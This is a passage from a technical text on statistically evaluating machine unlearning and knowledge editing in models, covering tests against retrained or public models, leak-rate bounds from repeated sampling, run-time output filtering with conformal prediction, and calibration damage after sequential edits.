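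If a company could afford to retrain its model, it would have no need to unlearn. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, therefore use the public model from which a company started as a substitute for the retrained one. Their test applies to language models that a company has fine-tuned on private questions and answers, and it has four steps:

1. Use another language model to pick out the key words in each answer to be forgotten.
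2. Record the probabilities that the edited model and the public model give to those words.
3. Calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of probabilities.
4. Do the same for similar questions that were not in the fine-tuning data, and subtract that gap, because fine-tuning on the retained data also changes the model's answers to questions it has never seen.

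Miao and colleagues convert the remaining gap into a p-value and treat a high value as successful unlearning. The correction seems to work, because in 200 comparisons with a real retrained model, it gave one outlier for Phi-1.5B and none for Llama 2-7B.

The p-value is a poor scale for the result, however, because it depends heavily on the amount of data. A Phi-1.5B model that had unlearned nothing scored 0.00005 when the forget set was 2% of the data, and 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ when it was 20%. The usual approximation is

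p ≈ 2 exp(−2nD²),

where n is the number of key words. If n grew tenfold, D grew by only about 14%, and the larger sample accounts for the rest of the change. Gradient ascent on the larger forget set raised the p-value by a factor of 15 million, but this corresponds to a gap only 6% smaller. With a forget set of one or two answers, almost any model would pass.

The result is also not a true p-value. True p-values for retrained models would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the retrained models' values were all between 0.90 and 1.00. Reporting D itself, with an interval from resampling whole questions, would be more informative.

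*Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (Becker and Liebig, 2022) proposes a score that needs only the edited model and the forget set. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data determine the parameters. In practice, they calculate the slope of each forgotten example's log-probability with respect to every parameter, square the slopes, add them up for each example, and average over the examples. The score is one divided by this average, and a lower score is supposed to mean that the model exposes less about the examples.

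Nobody knows what score a properly unlearned model should have. Becker and Liebig note that even a retrained model would not usually score zero, because it learns something about the forgotten examples from similar ones. For a single image, the scores of models that had unlearned nothing ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10¹³. Damage to the model can also lower the score, because loss gradients tend to be steep where a model is badly wrong. The score cannot show that any method succeeded, though it may help to rank methods on the same model.

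*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) applies hypothesis testing to an earlier step, choosing which data to remove. It considers requests to remove a whole domain, such as toxic language, when deleting every example would be impractical. The edited dataset must be easy to distinguish from the unwanted domain and hard to distinguish from the domain worth keeping. Pairs of normal curves can define "easy" and "hard". For example, separating the edited data from the unwanted domain might have to be at least as easy as separating two curves with means two standard deviations apart, and separating it from the wanted domain at least as hard as when the means are half a standard deviation apart. With 5% false alarms, a tester could then recognise the unwanted domain at least 64% of the time and the wanted one at most 13% of the time. These guarantees cover only the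 data, so the model still needs a separate audit.

### Traces near the forgotten examples

Most tests check the forgotten examples themselves. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, look at slightly altered copies of them. An edited classifier may treat a forgotten photograph much as a retrained one does and yet recognise more of its altered copies. They call this residual knowledge and measure it with the ratio

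r = (share of altered copies that the edited model classifies correctly) / (the same share for a retrained model).

If the edited model recognises 60 of 100 copies and the retrained model recognises 50, the ratio r is 1.2. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge with alterations of size about 0.03. Fine-tuning on the retained data alone left the average ratio about as high as in the original model. Gradient ascent lowered the ratio below 1 even on unaltered images, which suggests that it had damaged the model's ability to recognise them.

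It is unclear how much of the effect comes from incomplete unlearning. Hsu and colleagues give the retrained model a ratio of exactly 1, which amounts to comparing it with itself. Two models retrained from different seeds would also disagree on some altered images. Averaging the ratios adds an upward bias. If one retrained model recognises 40% of the copies of an image and another recognises 60%, the ratio is 1.5 or 0.67 depending on which is the numerator, and the average of the two is 1.08. An auditor should calculate r for pairs of retrained models and check whether the unlearned model's r is higher.

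Residual knowledge is mainly a concern for unlearning methods with a weak certificate or none, because a certificate also covers tests with altered images. Hsu and colleagues argue that residual knowledge can appear even in certified models, but their formula puts the probability of a markedly larger discrepancy at 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), which is about 0.003% for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

An attacker who kept a copy of the original model can also compare it with the unlearned one. Grimes and colleagues cite earlier work in which this comparison often revealed more about the removed data than the usual attacks on a single model. This was also true when the second model was fully retrained, so a perfect result in a comparison with retraining does not rule out this attack.

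### Showing that two models are equivalent

Many evaluations treat the lack of a significant difference as success. By that standard, the influence-function update that made only 63% of the required change would have passed with three seeds in each set, but not with fifty. This gives editors who want to pass an incentive to run as few models as possible.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the editor, who has to reject the assumption that the models differ by more than a stated margin. The editor fixes the margin before seeing the results and then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. This is the same as passing two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. Running fewer models widens the interval and makes the test harder to pass.

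Suppose the margin for the test loss is ±0.02, and losses have a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds. With ten seeds in each set, the interval extends 0.023 to either side of the observed difference, so the editor would fail even if the two averages were identical. The editor would need about 40 seeds in each set to have an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference.

The margin needs to be justified, for example by calculating how often a tester could detect an edited model from a shift that large. A shift of 0.02 is two-thirds of the standard deviation between retrained models. If the losses are normally distributed, a tester who accepts 5% false alarms could use that shift to detect 16% of edited models. If that is too many, the margin has to be smaller. The number of seeds grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving it to 0.01 would require about 155 seeds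 in each set.

The same approach works for an attack such as U-LiRA. If the attack's true accuracy is 50%, an auditor needs about 620 independent guesses to have an 80% chance of showing that its accuracy is below 55%, which corresponds to an ε of 0.2. Guesses about the same trained model are not independent, so 620 guesses about ten models provide much less evidence. The result would also bound only this attack's accuracy, and a better attack might still distinguish the models.

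Distributions with equal averages can still differ, so a thorough test would also set margins for the spread between models and for the worst-affected examples. If the claim requires every comparison to pass, each can be tested at the 5% level without a correction for multiple testing. But a method with no true differences can easily fail one comparison by chance. With ten independent comparisons, each with an 80% chance of passing, it would pass all ten only 11% of the time.

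## Bounding how often an edited language model still gives the removed answer

Editors of large language models can often support only claims about the model's outputs. Certificates need convex losses or noise that damages large networks, solvers can check only very small models, and few editors can afford to retrain for comparison. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) adds that owners of deployed models often no longer have all the training data. But anyone who can query the model can count how often it gives the removed answer.

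In many evaluations, the model answers each question once with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token (a word or part of a word) at every step. Deployed models usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. If an edited model begins with a refusal 60% of the time and with the removed name 40% of the time, greedy decoding produces only the refusal. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Llama 1 13B had memorised a passage of *The Great Gatsby*. Its greedy continuation differed slightly from the book, but with sampling it produced the exact text about one time in seven.

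### Bounds from repeated answers to one prompt

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sample n answers to a prompt and score each for leakage from 0 (nothing leaked) to 1 (everything leaked). The score can be yes-or-no, such as whether the answer contains a keyword, or graded, such as ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words the answer shares with a reference. Their bounds assume only that the answers are independent draws from the same distribution.

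For a yes-or-no score, they use the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the highest leak probability p at which a result with so few leaks would still occur with probability α. If none of the n answers leaks, the calculation is the same as for an audit without false alarms, and the bound is

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

If none of 1,000 responses gives the removed answer, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is 0.3%. One leak among the 1,000 would raise the bound to 0.47%, and ten would raise it to 1.7%.

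For a graded score, let F_n(x) be the share of sampled answers that score at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far this share can exceed the true one at any x. With probability at least 1 − α,

Pr(score > x) ≤ 1 − F_n(x) + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) for every x.

With 1,000 answers, the last term is 3.9%, so the bound is at least 3.9% even if every answer is clean. Reducing the term to 0.3% would take about 166,000 answers. It is large because it covers all thresholds at once, which lets the editor choose the threshold x after seeing the scores. An editor who fixes the threshold in advance can count every score above it as a leak and use the Clopper–Pearson bound instead.

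The same inequality bounds the mean score. The mean is the area above the curve of F between 0 and 1, so lowering the observed curve by the error term gives an upper limit. On a fine grid of thresholds, this limit is roughly the sample mean plus the error term. Scholten and colleagues bound the mean from both sides, which makes the term 0.043 for 1,000 answers, so a sample mean of 0.20 gives a limit of about 0.24. A low mean does not rule out serious leaks, because a mean of 0.01 could come from a slight overlap in every answer or from the complete secret in one answer out of a hundred. Scholten and colleagues therefore also derive a similar bound for the standard deviation.

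A leak rate of 0.3% can be high for a public service. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the failure probability, so a million queries at that rate would produce 3,000 leaks on average. The true rate may be much lower, but 1,000 clean answers are too few to establish that. It would take about three million clean answers to establish a rate of at most one leak per million queries on average.

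Clean results are also weak evidence that an edit has made a rare behaviour rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how probable a clean test is under two failure rates. With 520 prompts, a clean test is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

### What sampling found in unlearned models

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had edited to forget the Harry Potter books. Under greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten them. With sampling, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. They drew 1,024 answers per question and set α to 0.01, so a bound of 10% means that about 80 of the answers leaked. The high bounds therefore come from frequent leaks rather than too few samples.

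Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, repeated this kind of test on three benchmarks and asked what happens when someone tries again and again. For a yes-or-no score, their measure is the probability that at least one of k answers leaks. They sample n = 200 answers per question, and if c of them leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For a single question and a large k, this is very rough. With k = 128, it jumps from 0 if no answer leaks to 0.64 if one does, so only the average over many questions is informative.

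The table shows these averages for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors. A separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. NPO (negative preference optimization) is a common unlearning method that trains the model to make the removed answers less likely, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of it.

| Model | Leakage with 1 answer | With 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
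| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting looks too strong when those methods are compared with the retrained model. That model never saw the answers, yet it gave the right one at least once in 128 attempts for 62% of the questions. These successes must come from guesses, inferences from the wording of the question, or mistakes by the judge. NPO's leakage is 12 percentage points higher than the retrained model's, and BLUR-NPO's is lower.

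A leakage bound is hard to interpret without the same figure for a model that never saw the data. The Harry Potter result lacks this comparison, even though a model could learn some of the keywords from other sources. If retraining is too expensive, the public model from before fine-tuning could serve as the baseline, as in the test by Miao and colleagues.

Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty in the table as a remedy. It makes the model's answers to forgotten questions nearly deterministic, so repeated sampling rarely produces a different answer. This is safe only if the answer the model settles on is not the removed one. In their own tests the penalty greatly reduced the spread of leakage scores, but here it did no better than plain NPO. This is not an exact replication, because the two tests used different models, scores and sampling settings, and Scholten and colleagues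 also lowered the sampling temperature whenever the model was confident.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, samples answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. Its 4% leakage rate is impressive, but it trains on the test questions, so leakage on rephrased questions could be higher. A rate so far below the retrained model's 62% would also reveal the edit to anyone who compared the two.

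Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Many systems use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. On TOFU, raising p from 0.2 to 1.0 clearly increased leakage even at a low temperature, while raising the temperature with p at 0.2 hardly changed it. A low p excludes the improbable tokens with which a leak often begins. Scholten and colleagues used p = 0.9, so their bounds do not apply to a service that uses 1.0.

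The probability of leaking one exact sentence can be computed without sampling. As Cooper and colleagues explain, a single pass through the model gives the probability of every token in the sentence, and multiplying these gives the leak probability. But a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two tokens, too many to check individually. If their combined probability is 0.1%, estimating it by sampling with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 samples, which would contain about 100 leaks.

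Cooper and colleagues reduce this computation with a search that keeps the 20 or so most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of those that end close to the passage. For one passage, the search found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, using about as much computation as 20 samples. The result is a lower bound, so it can prove that a model leaks, but showing that it rarely does still requires an upper bound from sampling.

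### From one prompt to many

The bounds above apply to a single prompt. To make a claim about everything users might ask on a subject, the editor has to sample prompts as well.

Suppose an editor draws 200 prompts independently from those that users send, samples 50 answers to each, and finds no leak. Treating the 10,000 answers as independent would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the leak rate, or 300 leaks in a million queries. But if 1.4% of prompts leak every time and the rest never do, a million queries would produce about 14,000 leaks. A sample of 200 prompts would miss all the leaking ones about 6% of the time, however many answers the editor drew from each.

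The sample size in the correct calculation is the number of prompts. With 200 clean prompts, the 95% upper bound on the share of leaking prompts is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. More answers per prompt do not lower this figure, but they make the test more sensitive. Fifty answers will usually reveal a prompt that leaks 6% of the time, and 1,000 answers one that leaks 0.3% of the time. The same 10,000 answers would bound the overall leak rate more tightly if each came from a different prompt. If all of them were clean, the bound would be 0.03%.

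In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each prompt was to draw out a harmful behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They found that much of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, so the worst prompts deserve attention. They also found that if Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then −ln Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n.

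For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in a hundred has a leak probability of 0.01%, and the most dangerous in a thousand has 0.1%. The values of −ln Q are 9.2 and 6.9, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 3.9, which is a leak probability of about 2% for the most dangerous prompt in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have found no leaks.

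This method forecasts the worst case but does not bound it. Jones and colleagues fit the line to only the ten highest values in a test. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The experiments used unedited models, so they don't show whether the pattern holds after unlearning.

### Clustered answers and many edits

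When some answers do leak, the editor needs a standard error that allows for the similarity between answers to the same prompt. *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual correction, called the design effect. With m answers per prompt, the variance of the average is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 answers leak and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 15.7, so the answers are worth only about 640 independent ones. The 95% interval is then 0.9% to 3.1%, whereas the uncorrected one would be 1.7% to 2.3%. In practice, the editor can skip the formula, calculate the leak rate for each prompt, and take the standard error of those 200 rates.

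Whether the correction is needed depends on whether the claim covers only the tested questions or similar ones too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes performance on a fixed list of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the difference on 99 programming problems, each run five times. Pooling all 495 runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems, but about twice as wide as they should be for those 99 problems. An editor who has to remove only the answers to a fixed list of questions can therefore use the narrower interval, but a claim about a whole subject needs the wider one.

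*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* recommends putting paraphrases in the same cluster as the original question. If the 200 clean prompts were ten paraphrases for each of 20 facts, the safe sample size would be 20, and the upper bound on the share of leaking facts would be 14%.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that the usual clustered standard errors also tend to be too small with so few clusters. In the simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Resampling whole clusters, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does, works better with many clusters but fails when no answers leaked, because every resample then has no leaks either and the interval has zero width. Clopper–Pearson, applied to clusters, still gives a sensible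 bound in that case.

Testing many edits requires another correction. If an editor tests 100 edits and gives each a 95% bound, up to five will be wrong on average. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of edits, so all 100 bounds hold at once with 95% probability. If each edit is tested on one prompt and gives 1,000 clean answers, the correction raises each bound from 0.3% to 0.76%. It also keeps the bound valid when an editor tries 100 settings and keeps the one with the fewest leaks.

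The correction also changes which edits pass a fixed standard. If each edit has to show a leak rate below 1% with 1,000 independent answers, the correction reduces the maximum number of leaks allowed from four to one. Holm's method, which *evalci* also offers, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with α/100, the next with α/99, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is even less strict, because it limits only the expected share of false passes among the edits that pass.

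None of these bounds covers prompts unlike those the editor sampled. They also don't cover the model after further fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the distribution of its answers.

### Controlling outputs at run time

An operator can also check each answer before the user sees it. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, do this without changing any weights. A second language model, the verifier, scores how well an answer avoids the forgotten subject. If the score is too low, the first model tries again with the verifier's criticism in its prompt. The operator sets the maximum number of attempts in three steps:

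1. Run the loop on m calibration prompts until each has an acceptable answer, and record the number of attempts.
2. Sort these numbers and take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. At run time, stop after that many attempts and return the answer with the best score.

This is the same conformal calculation that set the threshold for steering a robot. With α = 10%, a new prompt from the same population has at least a 90% chance of getting an acceptable answer. A 10% failure rate is high when the removed answer is a secret, but lowering α to 0.3% would require at least 333 calibration prompts. The operator could also have the model refuse to answer when every attempt fails. Leaks would then occur only when the verifier made a mistake, and α would limit the share of refusals instead.

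The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can do worse. Across 14 tests, the share of acceptable answers ranged from 80.7% to 96.4%. The lowest figure came from a test with about 41 calibration questions. With so few, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points across calibration sets, so results near 81% should occasionally occur.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which accepts a limit on attempts only if a hypothesis test shows that its success rate is above 90%. With the inequality they suggest, even a limit that succeeds on every calibration prompt needs about 150 prompts to pass at the 5% level, compared with 29 for an exact binomial test. Testing several limits requires a correction for multiple testing, as testing several edits does.

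The guarantee also depends on the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier misjudges a share ε of the final answers, the guaranteed rate falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − ε. This ε can be much larger than the verifier's error rate on a single answer, because the loop keeps generating answers until one passes. If the model leaks on every attempt and the verifier has an independent 5% chance of missing each leak, a leak has about a 40% chance of getting through within ten attempts. In the experiments, the average number of attempts ranged from about 3 to 20.

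Calibration prompts must also resemble the prompts that users send. Across nine kinds of attack prompt, the limit needed for 90% success ranged from 6.4 to 15 attempts. With a common limit of 12, three kinds fell slightly short of 90%, which suggests that moderate differences do little harm. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method erases nothing and cannot protect a model if an attacker has its weights.

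Alkhatib and colleagues want to define unlearning as statistical control of a model's outputs, whether the operator changes the weights or filters the answers. Under their definition, the model must give acceptable answers to at least a share 1 − α of retained questions and fail on at least a share β of forgotten ones. If β is 99%, the model may answer at most 1% of forgotten questions correctly. An editor could support that 1% limit at the 95% confidence level by testing 299 independent prompts and getting no correct answers.

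They make three arguments against using closeness to retraining as the goal. One is that similar weights can behave very differently. In five image classifiers, flipping the signs of some first-layer weights moved the weight vector by at most 2% of its length but lowered accuracy by 12% to 82%. This is a good argument against measuring the distance between weights, but not against certificates with a small ε and δ. Such a certificate applies to every set of models, including the set of models that leak more than 1% of the time, so it limits differences in behaviour.

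They also cite a theorem that a model's owner could forge a training log showing that someone's data wasn't used. This weakens such logs as proof to outsiders, though an honest owner can still rely on a certificate. Their strongest argument is that even a retrained model may produce the unwanted output. They prompted an image generator whose training data excluded pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob, and it still drew him. Similarly, Moonshot's model kept most of its hacking ability without the cyberattack material.

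Alkhatib and colleagues answer three objections to their proposal. The first is that data-protection law restricts the use of personal data, not just what a model outputs, and they accept that this needs separate work on the weights. The second is that output control requires defining the harm in advance, and they reply that this at least makes the target explicit. However, a harm left out of the definition has no bound. The third is that attackers will not send prompts like those in the calibration set. Alkhatib and colleagues point to conformal methods for shifted data, but these generally need some information about the shift or a limit on its size, and an attacker can choose prompts that make the information wrong or exceed the limit.

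## Checking the edited model's own confidence

Many systems use a model's own probabilities to decide what to do with its answers. A help desk might send an answer straight to the customer if the model gives it a probability above 80%, and otherwise pass the question to a person. An edit can leave most answers unchanged and still make these probabilities misleading, so whoever edits the model has to test them separately.

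### Calibration and selective prediction

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.05. A signed version averages confidence minus accuracy. Here it is +0.05, which means the model is overconfident.

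Unsigned calibration error is biased upwards because chance deviations in the bins add up instead of cancelling. With 800 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.035.

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence is above a cutoff. This works if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, which calibration does not ensure. A model that gives every answer a probability of 75% and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no cutoff can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Conversely, halving all of a calibrated model's probabilities ruins its calibration but does not change how its answers rank by confidence.

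The risk-coverage curve measures how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. It plots the error rate among the answered questions (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). This coverage is unrelated to the coverage of an interval. Suppose a model gets three of four questions right both before and after an edit, but its one wrong answer goes from having the lowest confidence to having the highest.

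| Questions answered, most confident first | Error rate before the edit | Error rate after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 of 4 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 0% | 33% |
| 4 of 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Average (area under the curve) | 0.06 | 0.52 |

The area is the average error rate over all cutoffs. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but after the edit, using the model's confidence to choose which questions to answer is worse than choosing at random.

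### The effect of 1,000 edits on other facts

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, used this area to study models that answer with the help of retrieved documents. Such a model has to choose between the answer in a document and the one stored in its weights. Anand made 1,000 factual edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then tested it on 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the original model had answered correctly and with confidence.

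Each test question came with a passage. The passage either agreed with the model's original answer or asserted a different one, which it presented as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or with an unsupported appeal to authority. The score for a question and passage is

M = log P(other answer) − log P(original answer).

The sign of M shows which answer the model favours and its size shows how strongly, so sorting decisions by the size of M gives a risk-coverage curve.

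One of the editing methods was LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Anand ran it with both gentle and aggressive settings. The table also includes MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Rise in area |
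|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 0.6250 | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.6100 | 39.2 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.7 | 0.164 |
| Strongest random noise | 0.3725 | 26.0 | 0.088 |

Gentle LoRA left MMLU accuracy unchanged but raised the average error rate over all cutoffs by 10.7 percentage points. Apparently for the same model, error on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 0.217 to 0.342, while overall error rose far less. A routine calibration check would have missed the problem, because calibration error in Anand's capability tests rose only from 0.296 to 0.299. AlphaEdit reduced the model to guessing on MMLU, so its larger rise in error reflects general damage.

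Of the two methods with the clearest results, gentle LoRA shifted the typical decision toward the stored answer, while MEMIT shifted it toward the passage. Both raised the area by about 0.10, so an operator could not remove the harm simply by shifting every score.

The harm also appeared in ordinary question answering with a search system. The original model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.1% after gentle LoRA and 45.4% after MEMIT. This was a stress test, since every search returned an outdated document and a misleading one alongside the correct one.

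The scores were less useful for predicting which facts would fail. For gentle LoRA, the score after editing correctly ranked a fact that failed against one that did not 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the model's confidence before editing. For MEMIT, the figures were 51% and 60%. A larger area is therefore a warning about the model as a whole, but it does not reliably show which answers to distrust.

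### What the controls rule out

As the simplest control, Anand ran the whole evaluation without an edit and reproduced the original results exactly, so the pipeline adds no change. Adding random noise as large as the edit to the same layers hardly affected the area, so the size of the weight change is not the cause either.

General damage is harder to exclude. Anand added noise at five strengths, and even the strongest, which cut MMLU accuracy to 0.3725, raised the area less than MEMIT or gentle LoRA did. But this noise raised perplexity to about the same level as gentle LoRA did, and it raised the area by 0.088, about four-fifths of the increase from gentle LoRA. The twentyfold difference between gentle LoRA and matched noise therefore depends on using MMLU to judge whether two models are equally damaged.

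MMLU is also a coarse measure here. All the published scores are multiples of 0.0025, so the test probably had 400 questions. If an edit turned 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, the score would stay at 0.6275, but the 95% interval for the true change in accuracy would extend about 3 percentage points in either direction.

Another control trained each edit towards the answer to a different fact. With aggressive LoRA and 100 edits, these scrambled edits roughly halved the spread of the scores, as the real edits did. Anand concluded that the effect in that model came from fine-tuning in general, not from the content of the edits. With 1,000 edits, the scrambled versions damaged the models too badly for the comparison to be informative. The published checkpoints include no scrambled version of gentle LoRA, so its effect could also come from fine-tuning in general. In either case,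 an operator deciding whether to use the edited model would face the same harm.

Anand's bootstrap intervals concern the spread of the scores. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the scores after the edit divided by the standard deviation before it. The comparison is between MEMIT and random noise that did slightly more damage to MMLU:

| Passage | MEMIT's ratio minus the noise ratio | 95% interval |
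|---|---|---|
| False claim | −0.366 | −0.452 to −0.276 |
| Genuine update | −0.259 | −0.363 to −0.151 |
| Appeal to authority | −0.247 | −0.328 to −0.160 |

The interval for agreeing passages contained zero. These intervals show that MEMIT compresses the scores more than comparable noise does. They do not apply to the area under the curve. They also leave out variation in the edit itself, because they were computed by resampling the test results of models that had already been edited.

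### Variance from the order of the edits

MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate their weight changes by solving equations, so their results, like those of the unlearning method SSD, don't vary between seeds. Anand therefore used each seed to shuffle the order of the 1,000 edits.

Applying the same edits with AlphaEdit in three different orders gave MMLU accuracies of 0.275, 0.245 and 0.518. The standard deviation across orders is 0.15, about six times the standard error from a test of 400 questions. Someone who tried only one order could have reported either a ruined model or one that had kept most of its ability. Measuring edit success would not have revealed the difference, because Anand found that it stayed at 100% even in the ruined models.

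Order also mattered for gentle LoRA on a second language model, Mistral-7B. The area rose by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149 in three orders. Each rise was more than ten times the largest rise from matched noise, so the effect is real, but its size is very uncertain. The usual 95% interval for the average runs from −0.03 to 0.22, and narrowing it to ±0.02 would take about 28 orders. Anand therefore reports no average for Mistral.

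Order made less difference on Qwen. MEMIT raised the area by 0.102 and 0.107 in two orders, and aggressive LoRA raised it by 0.104 to 0.124 in three. The list of Qwen checkpoints has only one order for gentle LoRA, so the headline figure of 0.107 comes from a single run. Its exact size deserves little weight until someone repeats the run, because results for the same method varied so much on Mistral.

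Shuffling reorders the same 1,000 facts, but the next user of the method will edit different ones. A claim about the method therefore needs runs with different sets of facts as well as different orders. Changing the facts is the only option for editors designed to give the same matrix in any order, such as the sequential update by Liu, Liu and colleagues, because shuffling would again show no variance.

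### Underconfidence about the edited facts

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, studied the edited facts themselves. They tested ten language models with three editing methods. ROME rewrites weights in a layer that stores the fact, MEND uses a small trained network to compute the weight changes, and IKE puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. After each edit, they asked the model the original question and a paraphrase, and compared its accuracy with the probability it gave its answers.

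After ROME edits, Llama3-8B gave the new answer to the original questions 98.6% of the time, and its confidence was 0.045 below its accuracy. Some underconfidence is almost inevitable when accuracy is this close to 100%, because confidence has far more room to be too low than too high. Paraphrased questions are a better test. The table shows confidence minus accuracy on these questions after ROME edits, for the five models without instruction tuning.

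| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | −0.032 | −0.104 | 0.529 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.123 | −0.143 | 0.690 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −0.031 | −0.157 | 0.673 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.076 | −0.143 | 0.671 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.015 | −0.021 | 0.379 |

The difference also fell in the five instruction-tuned models, and a fall in all ten models is good evidence of a general tendency. But for Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, the change is no larger than the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Hasegawa and colleagues ran each condition once, so their standard deviations reflect only the uncertainty from that choice.

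The values before the edit are a weak baseline because they refer to the true answer, which the edit replaced. Qwen2.5-7B never gave the true answer, probably more because of the format of its replies than a lack of knowledge. The calibration error after editing is therefore more informative than the change from before.

Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that this underconfidence comes from the goal of editing. An edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is more probable than any other, and nothing in that goal raises the probability further to match the accuracy. In the help desk example, the system would send many correct answers to a person unnecessarily. Training on human feedback tends to make models overconfident, which partly offset the underconfidence in instruction-tuned models.

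Anand considers the two findings compatible because they concern different facts. The findings also need different remedies. An operator can reduce average underconfidence about edited facts by rescaling the probabilities, but rescaling Anand's scores would not change the area under the curve, because it preserves their order.

### Editing towards several answers

Some questions have more than one reasonable answer, and an edit that makes the model almost certain of one introduces a calibration error. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) introduces SoftEdit, which takes a list of answers with a target probability for each. If six of ten people answer A, three answer B and one answers C, the targets are 60%, 30% and 10%.

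SoftEdit changes only the last layer, and only the rows that produce the words in the listed answers. Its training loss has three parts:

1. Alignment matches the probabilities of the answers' first words to the targets, and trains the model to complete each answer correctly.
2. Generalisation makes the probabilities of the likely answers change together as the question changes, so that a paraphrase gets a similar distribution.
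3. Locality uses prompts that state one of the answers outright. The model should then give that answer nearly all the probability, which stops the edit from imposing the same distribution on every related question.

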